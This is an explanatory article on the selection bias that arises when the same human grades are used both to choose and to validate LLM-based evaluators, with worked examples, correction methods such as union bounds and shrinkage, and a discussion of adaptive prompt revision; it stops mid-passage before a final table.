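# Using the same human grades to choose an LLM evaluator and to validate it: selection bias and the reusable holdout

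## How human grades are used to choose an LLM evaluator

An LLM evaluator is a program or a prompted large language model (LLM) that passes or fails another model's outputs. Teams use evaluators because a model in production can write thousands of texts a day and people can't read them all. Ordinary code can check a reply's word count, but teams use an LLM for questions nobody knows how to write as code, such as whether a reply is rude. A company whose model answers customer emails might prompt a second model to fail any reply that promises a refund the company doesn't give.

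LLM evaluators make mistakes, so teams compare their verdicts with a person's. Often a team writes several candidate evaluators, has someone grade a batch of outputs as good or bad, and keeps the candidate that agrees best with those grades. The team then reports that agreement as evidence that the evaluator works. Using the same grades to choose and validate the evaluator can make it look better than it is. How much better depends mostly on how many grades the team has and how it arrived at its candidates.

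A team choosing an LLM evaluator needs human grades on its own outputs and can't rely on agreement measured on someone else's chat data. *Screening LLM Judges Without Ground Truth* (2026) collects some of the reasons. Strong evaluators have reached over 80% agreement with human preferences on general chat tasks, but agreement varies with the task and with the raters' expertise. Language models also favor text that they wrote themselves, and when they compare two answers, the order of the answers affects the verdict. In one experiment, two small models gave highly repeatable scores that correlated only weakly with those of a human panel, so checking an evaluator's consistency can't replace comparing it with people. *Adapting LLM Judges to Observed Human Annotation Policy through Soft Prompt Tuning* (2026) reports that even state-of-the-art evaluators deviate from human judgment systematically,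 so running them on more outputs won't average the errors away.

### Samples, populations and holdouts

Suppose an online shop has a model write its product descriptions, and one employee grades 300 of them. The population is the full distribution of outputs and grades that a claim about the evaluator covers. For the shop, that is every description the model would write under its current prompt, each paired with the grade this employee would give it. The shop only ever sees a sample of this population, the 300 graded descriptions.

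Agreement is the share of outputs on which the evaluator and the grader give the same verdict. The shop can measure agreement in its sample, but it wants to know the agreement in the whole population. Sample agreement is a fair guide to population agreement when the sample consists of independent draws, meaning that each description is picked at random from the population and picking one makes no other more or less likely to be picked. A sample of three hundred descriptions of the same kettle in different colors wouldn't meet this condition.

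If the draws are independent and the shop chose the evaluator before looking at any grades, sample agreement equals true agreement on average. If the true agreement is p and there are n grades, the typical error is √(p(1 − p)/n). For a true agreement of 80%, that is 4 percentage points with 100 grades and 10 points with 16. The formula fails if the shop looks at the grades before choosing the evaluator.

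The shop can also divide its grades, using 200 to choose among candidates and keeping the other 100 out of development to check the result. The 200 are its selection set, and the 100 are a holdout. The holdout is also a fresh set as long as it has influenced no choice. Suppose the chosen evaluator agrees with only 71% of the holdout grades, and somebody rewrites its prompt and runs it on the same 100 descriptions again. The shop still has a holdout, but it is no longer a fresh set, because the earlier result influenced the new prompt.

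### EvalGen, step by step

*Who Validates the Validators?* (Shankar, Zamfirescu-Pereira and colleagues, 2024) describes EvalGen, a tool that puts the whole practice of using human grades to choose an LLM evaluator into one interface. EvalGen runs inside ChainForge, an open-source program for testing prompts.

The user arrives with a prompt and a batch of outputs. GPT-4 reads the prompt and suggests criteria in plain language, each with a yes-or-no answer, about things like length or tone. The user edits these, deletes some, adds others, and decides for each whether code or a language model should check it. (Users who would rather see some outputs first can grade at least five before any criteria appear.)

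GPT-4 then writes one or more candidates for each criterion. Having several helps because at least one is more likely to match what the user wants, and because some of the generated code doesn't run. EvalGen tries each candidate on the outputs as soon as it is generated and discards the obviously broken ones.

This takes a while, and in the meantime the user grades outputs one at a time as good or bad. EvalGen picks the next output partly from the candidates' verdicts so far, and after every grade it updates its estimate of how well each candidate matches the user. The user can stop at any time. For each criterion, EvalGen then keeps the candidate with the highest alignment score, excluding any that exceed a limit the user can set on false alarms. Finally, a report card shows how well the chosen evaluators align with the same user grades that EvalGen used to choose them.

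To save time, the user grades each output as a whole instead of on each criterion, which affects what the scores mean. A good grade counts as a pass on every criterion, so a candidate evaluator that fails that output drops in the ranking. A bad grade doesn't show which criterion the output failed. For example, if a description is short enough but insulting, a sound word-count check will pass it, and the score will count that as a miss.

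### Working out an alignment score

EvalGen's measure has two ingredients:

Coverage = bad outputs that the evaluator fails ÷ all bad outputs

False failure rate = good outputs that the evaluator fails ÷ all good outputs

Writing C for coverage and F for the false failure rate, the alignment score is the harmonic mean of C and 1 − F:

Alignment score = 2 × C × (1 − F) ÷ (C + 1 − F)

When EvalGen scores a set of evaluators together, it counts an output as failed if any evaluator fails it. The alignment score is a harmonic mean, which stays close to the lower of its two components. This is useful when most outputs are good, because an evaluator that passes everything would agree with the grader most of the time but have zero coverage, and therefore an alignment score of zero.

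Here are ten graded descriptions from the shop, with the verdicts of two candidates.

| Description | Grade | Candidate A | Candidate B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | bad | fail | fail |
| 2 | bad | fail | fail |
| 3 | bad | fail | pass |
| 4 | bad | pass | pass |
| 5 | good | fail | pass |
| 6 | good | pass | pass |
| 7 | good | pass | pass |
| 8 | good | pass | pass |
| 9 | good | pass | pass |
| 10 | good | pass | pass |

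Candidate A catches three of the four bad descriptions, so C = 0.75. It wrongly fails one of the six good ones, so F = 0.17. Its alignment score is 2 × 0.75 × 0.83 ÷ (0.75 + 0.83), or about 0.79. Candidate B catches only two of the four bad descriptions but wrongly fails none of the good ones, so its score is 2 × 0.5 × 1 ÷ 1.5, or about 0.67. Both agree with the grader on eight of the ten descriptions, so they tie on plain agreement, but A has the higher alignment score.

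Suppose the employee had been in a milder mood and graded description 3 as good. A's score would fall to 0.69 and B's would rise to 0.80, so the shop would keep B. Changing one grade in ten changes the winner, and the shop would report a score of about 0.8 either way.

### The offline test

Before watching anyone use EvalGen, Shankar and colleagues tested its selection method on two tasks. In the medical task, GPT-3.5-Turbo extracted facts such as symptoms and medications from 84 transcripts of doctor-patient calls, without revealing the patient's identity. In the product task, the same model wrote descriptions of 100 Amazon products. Two of the researchers graded every output and found 68% of the medical outputs and 51% of the product outputs good. EvalGen received only 16 of these grades per task, because the researchers thought it impractical to ask a user to grade 80 or 100 outputs in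 one sitting.

Shankar, Li and colleagues (2024) built SPADE, the comparison system, to work without anyone editing the criteria. SPADE reads the successive versions of a prompt, on the assumption that a developer who adds an instruction such as "don't mention race" is revealing a criterion. A language model turns these edits into candidate criteria. SPADE then looks for the smallest set of candidates that keeps coverage above a minimum and the false failure rate below a maximum on the labeled examples. In the test, it received every label.

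| | Medical, EvalGen | Medical, SPADE | Product, EvalGen | Product, SPADE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grades used for selection | 16 | 84 | 16 | 100 |
| Evaluators kept | 3 | 5 | 4 | 9 |
| Coverage | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.73 | 0.49 |
| False failure rate | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.39 | 0.39 |
| Alignment score | 48.29% | 48.29% | 66.46% | 54.35% |

These evaluators made many errors. With a coverage of 0.33, EvalGen's medical set passed about 18 of the 27 bad outputs. On the product task, its evaluators wrongly failed about 20 of the 51 good descriptions.

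EvalGen's scores of 48.29% and 66.46% are better evidence than they may look, because most of the grades behind them are close to a holdout. The researchers computed the scores on all 84 medical outputs and all 100 product outputs, but they used only 16 grades from each task to pick the winning candidates. The other 68 medical grades and 84 product grades played no part in that choice. The separation wasn't perfect, since the scores still include the 16 selection grades. The researchers also used the full set of labels to set the ceiling on false failures for the product task. They started at 10%, found that SPADE could produce no viable set, raised the limit to 40%, and ran EvalGen with the same figure. And since two of the researchers had graded every output, what they saw could have shaped the criteria that the team wrote for EvalGen.

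SPADE chose its evaluators using the same labels that were later used to score them. If this reuse biased the comparison, it probably favored SPADE, yet EvalGen tied on one task and won on the other. But EvalGen also had criteria written by people, so we can't tell from this test how much of its win came from the way it selects candidate evaluators.

A user of EvalGen is in SPADE's position. Someone who grades 16 outputs gets a report card based on those 16, after EvalGen has searched for the candidates that do best on exactly those 16. The offline scores are no guide to how far such a report card can stray, because the researchers didn't publish the two numbers side by side. (The practitioners who tried the tool did go on to look over its verdicts on ungraded outputs, by eye.)

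### What current tools do

Many tools still score an evaluator on the same human grades used to tune it. LangChain's *Introducing Align Evals* (2025) describes a feature in which a person grades a "golden set" of examples, then rewrites the evaluator's prompt and tests every version against that set. The "alignment score" is the percentage of examples on which the evaluator matches the human. LangChain's *Improving LLM-as-judge evaluators using human feedback* recommends starting with at least 20 examples and addresses overfitting (fitting the quirks of the examples at hand) in a closing tip to label more examples and test again. Arize offers a similar loop in which a coding agent revises the evaluator until agreement reaches a target. *LLM-Judge ↔ Human Alignment*, from the annotation tool Potato, calls this workflow "standard" and suggests 100 to 200 labels.

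*Human-Centered Design Recommendations for LLM-as-a-Judge* (Pan, Ashktorab and colleagues, 2024) describes a similar, earlier tool from IBM. Users picked the best outputs without knowing which model wrote them. They then used the resulting agreement rate to help decide whether to change the evaluator's settings and run it again.

In all of these, a person or an agent looks at the disagreements and writes a new candidate in response, whereas EvalGen picks from candidates it already has.

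Databricks automates the rewriting. Its guide, *Align LLM judges with human feedback*, describes an optimizer that adjusts the evaluator using at least 10 graded examples, preferably 50 to 100. Databricks also supplies code that compares the old and new evaluators on a list named "test_traces". The guide doesn't tell users to keep those examples away from the optimizer, although the name suggests a holdout, and a hurried user could easily use the same examples for both steps.

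Other tools and guides do split the grades. *AlignEval* (Yan, 2024) presents an app that scores evaluators both with and without a split. After labeling 20 examples, users can write an evaluator and see its scores on those same labels. After 50, they can use an automatic mode that divides the labels into a development half and a test half, tries out changes on the first, and scores the result on the second. Yan's example uses F1, which combines the share of failures the evaluator catches with the share of its flagged outputs that are real failures. F1 rose from 0.571 to 0.722 on the development half and was 0.727 on the test half. The close match is reassuring, but with 25 examples in each half it could be luck, and Yan warns that scores on the two halves sometimes diverge significantly.

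Shreya Shankar, first author of the EvalGen paper, now recommends a stricter procedure than EvalGen's report card. In hamel.dev's *AI Evals*, she and Hamel Husain advise 100 to 200 labels for each kind of failure. The team can use 10 to 20 percent of them as examples in the evaluator's prompt, and uses 40 to 45 percent for development. It reserves the rest for one final test on examples that have influenced no decision. If that test reveals overfitting, the team resumes development and finds a new test set.

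An example in TruLens' *From Judge Scores to Evidence* (2026) follows nearly the same plan, with 24 news summaries for development, 24 for choosing among rubrics, and 24 left untouched until the rubric was final. On the last 24, the new rubric brought the evaluator's numerical scores closer to the experts', but when TruLens converted the scores to pass or fail, agreement dropped from 22 summaries to 20. A difference of two summaries proves little, but selection didn't bias it, because those summaries weren't used to choose the rubric.

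Researchers sometimes hold out human labels for validation but also use them to choose the evaluator. In *Knowledge-Verified Emergent Deception in LLM Agents Under Conflicting Incentives* (2026), annotators labeled 30 held-out dialogues only after the grading prompt was final, so the labels could not influence the prompt. But each candidate model then had to reach a minimum level of agreement on the 30 development dialogues and on the 30 held-out ones. The held-out labels therefore helped decide which model became the evaluator, and they were no longer a fresh set when the paper reported agreement on them.

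### The question

In the SPADE paper, Shankar and colleagues define coverage and the false failure rate over every run a system might produce. They acknowledge that neither can be computed, because nobody has all those runs, so both have to be estimated from a labeled sample. Everyone who grades outputs relies on a sample in the same way, and for a single evaluator chosen in advance, the resulting error is the modest one calculated above.

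Usually, a team compares several candidate evaluators against the same person's grades, keeps the one with the highest agreement, and reports that agreement as, say, 90%. This makes it harder to estimate how often the evaluator would agree with that person on new outputs from the same population, graded by the same standards.

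## Why the best-scoring candidate is overrated, and the correction for a fixed list

Suppose the shop has four candidate evaluators, and each would agree with its employee on exactly 75% of all the descriptions its model could write. The employee grades 16 descriptions. Each candidate matches 12 of the 16 grades on average, but chance moves each count up or down by a grade or two. The shop keeps the candidate with the highest count, which averages 13.7 if the four candidates' errors are independent. The shop then reports about 86% agreement for an evaluator that will agree with the employee 75% of the time.

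The winner's curse is the upward bias in the measured score of a candidate chosen because its score was highest. It arises even when each candidate's score is an unbiased estimate, because a candidate is more likely to come first when luck has raised its score.

The score of an evaluator chosen before the grading has only ordinary sampling error, which averages out over many repetitions. Choosing the top scorer after the grading favors candidates whose scores chance raised, so the winner's score is too high on average.

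The winner's curse also differs from overfitting, which makes a model do worse on new examples. The shop's four candidates were finished before the grading began, so choosing one made its reported score wrong without making the candidate itself worse.

People who test many hypotheses at once worry about a related problem, that at least one test will give a false alarm. Even with no false alarms, the shop could correctly conclude that its winner beats a coin toss and still report 86% when the true figure is 75%.

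### The size of the bias

Let K candidates share the same true agreement p, and let n be the number of grades. Each candidate's measured agreement is p plus an error. That error is roughly normal, with a mean of zero and the standard error √(p(1 − p)/n) from the previous section. A candidate's score is therefore p plus the standard error times a draw from the standard normal distribution, the bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The highest score is p plus the standard error times the largest of K such draws, so on average:

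Bias = √(p(1 − p)/n) × κ(K)

Here κ(K) is the expected maximum of K independent standard normal draws. The larger of two draws equals their average plus half the distance between them. The expected average is zero and the expected distance is 2/√π, or about 1.13, so κ(2) is about 0.56. For larger K, people look the value up or simulate it.

This is the bias for candidates that all truly agree 75% of the time:

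| Candidates | κ(K) | Bias on 16 grades | Bias on 100 grades |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.56 | 6 points | 2 points |
| 4 | 1.03 | 11 points | 4 points |
| 16 | 1.77 | 19 points | 8 points |

The normal curve is only an approximation on 16 grades, since no candidate can match more than 16 of them. An exact binomial calculation still gives 11 points for four candidates, but it gives 17 points instead of 19 for sixteen candidates.

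Adding candidates raises the bias slowly. Even with 30 options, the expected overestimate is only about two standard errors, according to *The Optimizer's Curse and How to Beat It*. The common approximation of κ(K) by √(2 ln K) works only for large K, as Hu and Tang (2026) warn in *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops*. For four candidates it gives 1.67 instead of 1.03, which would turn an 11-point bias into an 18-point one.

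### Candidates that make the same mistakes

The formula assumes that the candidates' errors are independent. But the shop scores every candidate on the same 16 descriptions, and one language model may have written all the candidates from the same criterion. If the descriptions happen to be easy, every score rises together, which gives no candidate an advantage.

Hu and Tang therefore split each error into a part that all candidates share and a part that belongs to one candidate. When the candidates are equally good, only the unshared part adds to the winner's curse. If the correlation between two candidates' errors is ρ, the bias is multiplied by √(1 − ρ). With a correlation of 0.5, the 11-point bias for four candidates on 16 grades falls to 8 points. If the candidates were exact copies, there would be no winner's curse, though the score could still be off by sampling error.

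A team can estimate the unshared part without grading anything. When two pass-or-fail evaluators give different verdicts on an output, exactly one of them matches the grade. So if equally good candidates disagree on a share d of outputs, the unshared standard error is √(d/(2n)). Independent candidates that each match 75% of the grades would disagree on 37.5% of outputs, which gives the same 11 points as before. If they disagree on only 10%, the bias for four candidates on 16 grades is about 6 points.

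Hu and Tang measured this in experiments where language models rewrote their own instructions, four versions at a time. The unshared part made up roughly 44 to 60% of the error variance in each rewrite's measured gain. Some of the shared error came from comparing every rewrite with the same existing instruction, so the unshared percentage could be different for evaluators that a team scores without such a comparison.

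### The optimizer's curse and model selection

The idea is older than language models. Smith and Winkler (2006), *The Optimizer's Curse*, cites a 1971 article by Capen, Clapp and Campbell on competitive bidding and a 1974 note by Brown on biased revenue estimates for investment projects. Smith and Winkler studied decision analysis, and showed that when someone estimates the value of each option and picks the one with the highest estimate, that option will on average be worth less than its estimate, even if every estimate is unbiased.

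Their paper includes a simulation with three options, which also covers the more realistic case where some options are better than others. The original figures were wrong, and the two published new ones in *Correction to: "The Optimizer's Curse"* (2007) after a reader noticed the error. The corrected figures, in units of one standard error, are:

| Gap between neighboring true values | Expected disappointment | Chance of choosing the best option |
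|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.85 | 33% |
| 1 | 0.54 | 73% |
| 2 | 0.21 | 92% |
| 3 | 0.07 | 98% |

The original paper gave 0.22 for a gap of 1 and 0.05 for a gap of 2, which made the problem look much milder. Suppose the shop's candidates truly agree 64%, 75% and 86% of the time. With 16 grades, these rates are about one standard error apart, and the winner's score is still about 6 points too high on average. With 100 grades, they are about two and a half standard errors apart, and the bias is less than half a point. The bias shrinks because more grades reduce the noise in each score and make a weaker candidate less likely to win by luck.

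A disappointing result isn't always due to the winner's curse. *Inference on Winners* (Andrews, Kitagawa and McCloskey, 2023) examines a trial of job training for high-school dropouts at 13 American sites. Twelve showed little effect, but in San Jose, participants earned over $6,500 more than the control group in the third and fourth years. The government tried to copy the San Jose program at 12 other sites, where estimated earnings over the same period fell by $1,135. Simulations based on the original trial showed that the usual estimate for a winning site would be too high about 85% of the time. But correcting the San Jose estimate changed it little, so the paper concludes that the winner's curse alone couldn't explain the failure. A team whose evaluator does badly on new outputs should also check whether the outputs or the grading have changed.

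Machine learning researchers face the same problem when they choose a model's settings by its score on a validation set. In *On Over-fitting in Model Selection and Subsequent Selection Bias in Performance Evaluation*, Cawley and Talbot (2010) trained a classifier on artificial data and chose its settings separately on each of 100 validation sets of 64 examples. They describe the validation error of the winning settings as "strongly biased". With validation sets of 256 examples, the chosen settings clustered more tightly around the true best.

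They also tested 13 standard datasets with cross-validation, which trains on part of the data and tests on the rest, in rotation. Some researchers choose their settings once, using all the data, before the rotation starts. On all 13 datasets, this shortcut gave a lower error estimate than repeating the choice within each round, by 0.02 to 1.19 percentage points. Those gaps are small compared with the 11 points above, but many were as large as the differences between competing algorithms, even with only two settings to choose.

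Noisy selection can also lead to a worse choice. Cawley and Talbot compared a simple classifier with a flexible version that had a separate setting for every input. On the "heart" dataset, the flexible version had the better selection score but got 22.8% of test examples wrong, against 16.7% for the simple one. The flexible version could have reproduced the simple one exactly, but the search found settings that fit the quirks of the sample. A longer list of evaluators carries a similar risk if most of the additions are poor, because each poor evaluator could score best by chance.

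### A correction for a fixed list

A team can allow for selection by widening its margin of error, as long as it has a fixed list, meaning a set of candidates settled without any use of the grades that will score them. The correction starts from Hoeffding's inequality, which limits how far an average of independent values between 0 and 1 is likely to stray from its true mean. Agreement is such an average, with a 1 for every match and a 0 for every mismatch. For a single evaluator named in advance:

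P(measured agreement is off by at least t) ≤ 2 × exp(−2nt²)

With k candidates, the chance that at least one of them is off by t or more can't exceed the sum of their separate chances. This is called the union bound:

P(any candidate is off by at least t) ≤ 2k × exp(−2nt²)

Let δ be the risk of error the team will accept, such as 0.05 for 95% confidence. Setting the right-hand side equal to δ and solving for t gives the half-width of the interval around each score:

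t = √(ln(2k/δ)/(2n))

With probability at least 1 − δ, every candidate's true agreement lies within t of its measured agreement. The winner is one of those candidates, so the interval holds for it whatever rule the team used to pick it. The union bound works however the candidates' errors are related. *A Flexible Defense Against the Winner's Curse* (Zrnic and Fithian, 2024) uses it for this reason to analyze leaderboards, where every model takes the same test.

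To apply the bound, a team has to count its candidates correctly. EvalGen's product task had four criteria. If GPT-4 had written five candidates for each, there would have been 20 candidates. EvalGen keeps one per criterion, so there would have been 5 × 5 × 5 × 5 = 625 possible sets. A claim about the final set's agreement has to allow for all 625 sets, while claims about individual evaluators have to allow for only the 20 candidates. Candidates that EvalGen discards because their code crashes don't count, since it can detect a crash without using the grades.

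These are the half-widths at 95% confidence:

| Possible choices | 16 grades | 100 grades | 300 grades |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, named in advance | 34 points | 14 points | 8 points |
| 4 | 40 points | 16 points | 9 points |
| 20 | 46 points | 18 points | 11 points |
| 625 | 56 points | 23 points | 13 points |

They are much larger than the earlier biases because they have to allow for bad luck as well as average luck. If a chosen set matches 15 of 16 grades, its measured agreement is 94%, but the lower limit is about 38%, worse than a coin toss.

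The small sample widens the interval more than the selection does. With 100 grades, choosing from 625 sets instead of naming one in advance adds 9 points to the half-width. Cutting the grades from 100 to 16 adds 20 points even with only one candidate. The half-width depends on the number of candidates only through its logarithm, so a half-width of 10 points requires 185 grades for a single evaluator and 507, or 2.7 times as many, for the best of 625 sets.

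All of this assumes that the list is fixed and that the graded outputs are independent draws from the population. EvalGen's sampler doesn't meet the second condition. In their user study, Shankar and colleagues had it alternate between outputs that the candidates' verdicts marked as likely bad and outputs that looked fine, to try to collect a balance of good and bad grades.

### Coverage and the alignment score

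The half-widths above are for plain agreement, which uses every grade, but coverage uses only the bad outputs. About a third of the outputs in EvalGen's medical task were bad, so a random sample of 16 would contain about five. With five bad outputs, the half-width for the coverage of one evaluator chosen in advance is 61 points. For the best of 625 sets it is 101 points, so the interval includes every possible coverage from 0 to 100%.

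Hoeffding's inequality doesn't apply directly to the alignment score, because the score isn't an average over outputs and combines coverage and the false failure rate, which have different denominators. A team can still get a valid interval by bounding the two rates separately, giving each bound half of the allowed error probability. The score's lower limit is then calculated from the lowest plausible coverage and the highest plausible false failure rate.

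Suppose the shop has grades for 100 descriptions, 32 of them bad. Its chosen set catches 24 of the bad descriptions and wrongly fails 12 of the 68 good ones, for an alignment score of 0.79. The lower limit on that score would be 0.56 if the shop had named the set in advance, but it is 0.42 if the set was the best of 625.

### Sharper intervals

Hoeffding's inequality is easy to use, but its intervals are wider than necessary when agreement is high, because it allows for the most variable case, a true agreement near 50%. Exact binomial intervals are narrower. To combine them with the union bound, a team divides δ by the number of candidates. If the best of 625 sets matches 90 of 100 grades, Hoeffding's lower limit is 67.5% and the exact one is about 73.5%. The exact method needs the same conditions as before, and software computes it instantly, so there is little reason to prefer Hoeffding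 for plain agreement.

The union bound also gives wider intervals than necessary when candidates resemble each other, because it makes the same correction for 625 near-copies as for 625 unrelated candidates. A team that knows how the candidates' errors vary together can calculate simultaneous intervals from that joint distribution instead. Zrnic and Fithian note that this can be a significant improvement when errors are highly correlated. But 16 grades are far too few to estimate how the errors of 625 sets vary together.

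Zrnic and Fithian's own method, the zoom correction, assigns most of the allowed risk of error to the close competitors and little to candidates that never had a realistic chance of winning, so the interval gets narrower as the winner pulls ahead. On data from Chatbot Arena, where people vote between two models' answers, it reduced the list of models that might truly have the highest win rate from nine to six.

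The zoom correction needs no assumption about how the candidates' errors are related, but it helps only when some candidates score far below the winner. When it relies on the union bound, it improves the lower limit only if the worst candidate trails the winner by more than four half-widths. With 625 sets, 100 grades and Hoeffding's half-width, that is a gap of 90 points, which is very unlikely. With 1,000 grades, a gap of about 29 points is enough.

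Economists have developed another approach, called inference on winners. A conventional 95% interval around a winner's score can contain the true value far less than 95% of the time. If the candidates are equally good and their errors are independent and normal, the interval contains the true value 95% of the time with two candidates, 90% with four and only 67% with sixteen. The 2019 version of *Inference on Winners* shows the same pattern with 10 and 50 options.

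Andrews and colleagues correct this by taking into account that the winner had to beat the runner-up. If the runner-up scored 85%, the winner's score must be above 85%, so it follows a normal curve with everything below 85% cut off. Their method estimates the winner's true agreement as the value that would make its observed score the median of that truncated curve. A winner far ahead of its rivals needs almost no correction, because the cut removes very little of the curve.

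When the top candidates have similar scores, however, this conditional method produces very wide intervals. Andrews and colleagues applied it to estimates of how much growing up in different American neighborhoods raises a child's later income. For the selected neighborhoods, the conditional intervals averaged 21.46 percentile points wide, compared with 1.13 for conventional intervals. *Selective inference is easier with p-values* (2024) finds that the conditional method can outperform simultaneous intervals only when some of the p-values are conservative, which here means roughly that some of the other candidates' true scores are below the level being tested.

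Andrews and colleagues therefore recommend a hybrid of conditional and simultaneous intervals, whose average width in the neighborhood data was 3.58 points. *Infer-and-widen, or not?* (2024) points out that the hybrid's guarantee holds on average over the candidates that might have won, but no longer for each one separately. That is usually enough for a team reporting on one evaluator. Both methods assume that scores are approximately normal and that their variances and correlations are known or easy to estimate. These assumptions are reasonable with a few candidates and several hundred grades, but not with 625 sets and 16 grades.

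### Shrinkage

Intervals show how wrong the winning score could be. Shrinkage gives a better single estimate by pulling each score toward the average of all candidates:

Shrunk score = average + w × (score − average)

The weight w is the share of the variance between scores that reflects real differences between candidates. Suppose the shop's candidates average 75% on 16 grades, with a standard deviation of 12 points. Independent sampling errors alone would produce a standard deviation of about 10.8 points. The variances are therefore 144 in total and about 117 from sampling error, which leaves 27 for real differences, so w is 27/144, or 0.19. A winner that scored 94% is 19 points above the average, and shrinkage keeps only about a fifth of that lead, for an estimate of about 78%. If every candidate has the same number of grades and the same error size, shrinkage doesn't change which one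 wins.

Smith and Winkler recommend a Bayesian version of this, which they call "disciplined skepticism". Before seeing the scores, the analyst writes down a prior, which is a distribution of plausible values, and then uses the scores to update it. *The optimizer's curse* (2026), a blog post, mentions an article published a year after Smith and Winkler's that independently proposed much the same remedy.

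Shrinkage worked well on average in Hu and Tang's experiments. With 16 test items, the winning rewrites' measured advantage over the other rewrites was 5.0 points too high, and after shrinkage it was within 0.6 points of the advantage on separate data. But a single run gives only a rough estimate of the shrinkage weight, which runs from 0 to 1, because the estimates had a standard deviation of 0.12 to 0.21.

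A poor prior can also make the result badly overconfident. Andrews and colleagues tested a common form of shrinkage that assumes true effects follow a normal curve. In simulations of 50 American regions, its intervals contained the true value anywhere from 1% to over 80% of the time, and coverage tended to be lower where the normal curve fitted badly. A team with five candidates has no good way to check the shape of its prior, so shrinkage is better for correcting the reported score than for guaranteeing a minimum.

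### Keeping every candidate

A team can also combine all its evaluators instead of picking one. Li (2026), in *Calibrate, Don't Curate*, combined the verdicts of a panel of evaluators into a probability that one answer is better than another, weighting each evaluator by its record on labeled examples. Even an evaluator that is usually wrong can help, because the method learns to reverse its verdicts. On RewardBench 2, a benchmark of 1,865 comparisons with known answers, the full panel of 174 models had a log loss (a penalty for confident mistakes) of 0.006, compared with 0.013 for the five most accurate models.

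Li wanted accurate probabilities. Dropping weak evaluators sometimes gave better plain accuracy before calibration, so a team that only needs pass-or-fail verdicts may gain less from keeping them all. Li fitted the weights on half of the labels and scored the panel on the other half. A team that fitted the weights and scored the panel on the same grades would still get an inflated score. The correction for 625 sets wouldn't cover this, because the weights come from the grades and so the weighted panel wasn't on a list fixed in advance.

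## Why revising candidates in response to their scores is more dangerous

The correction for a fixed list applies when a team writes its candidates, collects its grades, picks a winner and stops there. Most teams go on to revise their candidates. Suppose the shop's best evaluator matches 80 of 100 grades. The employee reads the 20 disagreements and notices that the evaluator fails every description with an exclamation mark. The employee then adds a line to the prompt allowing exclamation marks and runs the new version on the same 100 descriptions, where it matches 87 grades.

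Some of that gain is probably real, because reading disagreements is a good way to find what is wrong with a prompt. But the shop wrote the new prompt in response to those 100 grades, so it couldn't have put that prompt on a fixed list beforehand. The choice of what to test next is called adaptive when it depends on earlier results from the same data, as it did here.

*Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse* (Dwork, Feldman and colleagues, 2015) describes adaptive analysis as a chain of steps, each of which takes in the same data and the outputs of all the earlier steps. Its examples include tuning a model's settings and deciding when to stop. A statistical guarantee for one step assumes that the earlier outputs it uses don't depend on the data. In an adaptive analysis those outputs do depend on the data, so the guarantee can fail even if every step would be sound on fresh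 data.

### Which steps are adaptive

EvalGen mixes adaptive and non-adaptive steps:

| Step | Adaptive? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 writes candidates for criteria that the user settled before grading | No | The grades can't affect the list, even if the user grades while GPT-4 writes |
| EvalGen keeps the top scorer for each criterion | No | It picks from a fixed list |
| The user changes the limit on false alarms after seeing scores | No | A different candidate may win, but the list stays the same |
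| The user grades some outputs, then chooses criteria | Yes | The criteria depend on grades that will later score them |
| The user rewrites a prompt after reading its disagreements | Yes | The new candidate depends on the grades |
| The user dislikes the report card and runs the whole procedure again on the same grades | Yes | The first results shape the second list |

A second run isn't adaptive if the user wrote both lists of candidates before grading anything. Two lists of 20 then amount to one fixed list of 40. Choosing criteria after grading five outputs also does no harm if the user excludes those five when computing the scores. But almost every step in the workflows from LangChain, Arize and Databricks is adaptive.

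A developer learns far more from a list of disagreements than from a score. Because the developer already knows the evaluator's verdicts, they can use the list to work out the human grade on every output. If they paste five of the disagreements into the prompt as worked examples, the evaluator will probably get those five right next time. On 100 grades, that can raise the score by up to 5 points without any improvement on new outputs.

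### Why the fixed-list correction fails

Suppose the shop has revised its prompt ten times and so tested eleven versions. The union bound has to cover every prompt that the shop could have tested if the grades had come out differently, so the shop can't rely on the half-width of 17 points that the bound gives for eleven candidates on 100 grades.

An evaluator's score on 100 grades can take 101 values. If each value could lead to a different rewrite, ten scores allow 101¹⁰, or about 10²⁰, possible sequences, each with its own eleventh prompt. A union bound over all these prompts has a half-width of 50 points. The right count is unknown, but this one is too high, because no real developer would plan different rewrites for scores of 83 and 84.

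In *Guilt Free Data Reuse*, Dwork, Feldman and colleagues describe revising candidates in response to their scores as an implicit multiple comparisons problem, which the statisticians Gelman and Loken call the "garden of forking paths". The team makes only one series of revisions, but the grades determine which one. Few samples of 100 grades would be badly misleading about a prompt chosen in advance, but a developer who has seen the sample can end up with a prompt for which that sample is misleading.

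Nakkiran and Błasiok's *The Generic Holdout* gives an extreme example. A researcher collects data on 20 random people, writes down their names, and proposes that at least 99% of all people have one of those names. The data support this perfectly, but a second sample would refute it.

One can correct for all the forks if there are few enough of them. *Which Self-Improvements Should We Trust?* (2026) does this for AI agents that repeatedly rewrite themselves and test the result on one benchmark. Its method reveals only whether each change passed, and divides the allowed risk of error among all possible sequences of pass/fail results.

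### One hundred coin-flipping evaluators

Suppose the shop has 100 grades and 100 evaluators, and each evaluator decides by flipping a coin, so its true rate of agreement with the employee is 50%.

Each score has a standard error of 5 points, and the expected maximum of 100 standard normal draws is about 2.5, so the best evaluator scores about 62% on average (62.48% by exact binomial calculation). This is the winner's curse, and the fixed-list correction accounts for it. The half-width for 100 candidates is 20 points, so the lower limit is about 42%, which is below the true value of 50%.

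Reversing all the verdicts of an evaluator that scored 43% would raise its score to 57%. So the shop reverses the verdicts of every evaluator that scored below half, leaves the others alone, and takes a majority vote of all 100 on each description, settling ties with a coin toss. The vote agrees with about 79% of the grades.

Each evaluator's original score is typically a few points above or below 50%, and reversal turns any score below 50% into one equally far above it. A normal draw falls an average of √(2/π), or about 0.8, standard deviations from its mean. Here that is 4 points, so the evaluators average 54% after the reversals.

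On any one graded description, each evaluator now has a 54% chance of matching the grade, independently of the others. The number that match therefore averages 54, with a standard deviation of 5. The vote is right when more than 50 match, and 50 is 0.8 standard deviations below the average, so a normal approximation gives the vote about a 79% chance of being right. The exact binomial calculation, counting half of the ties as right, gives 78.7%.

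Reversing the grades of an evaluator that flips a coin still leaves them random. On a new description, each evaluator therefore has a 50% chance of matching the human grade, and so does their vote.

For k evaluators and n grades, the vote's agreement with the old grades is approximately:

Vote's agreement = Φ(√(2k/(πn)))

Here Φ(z) is the share of the standard normal curve that lies below z. The formula gives these results:

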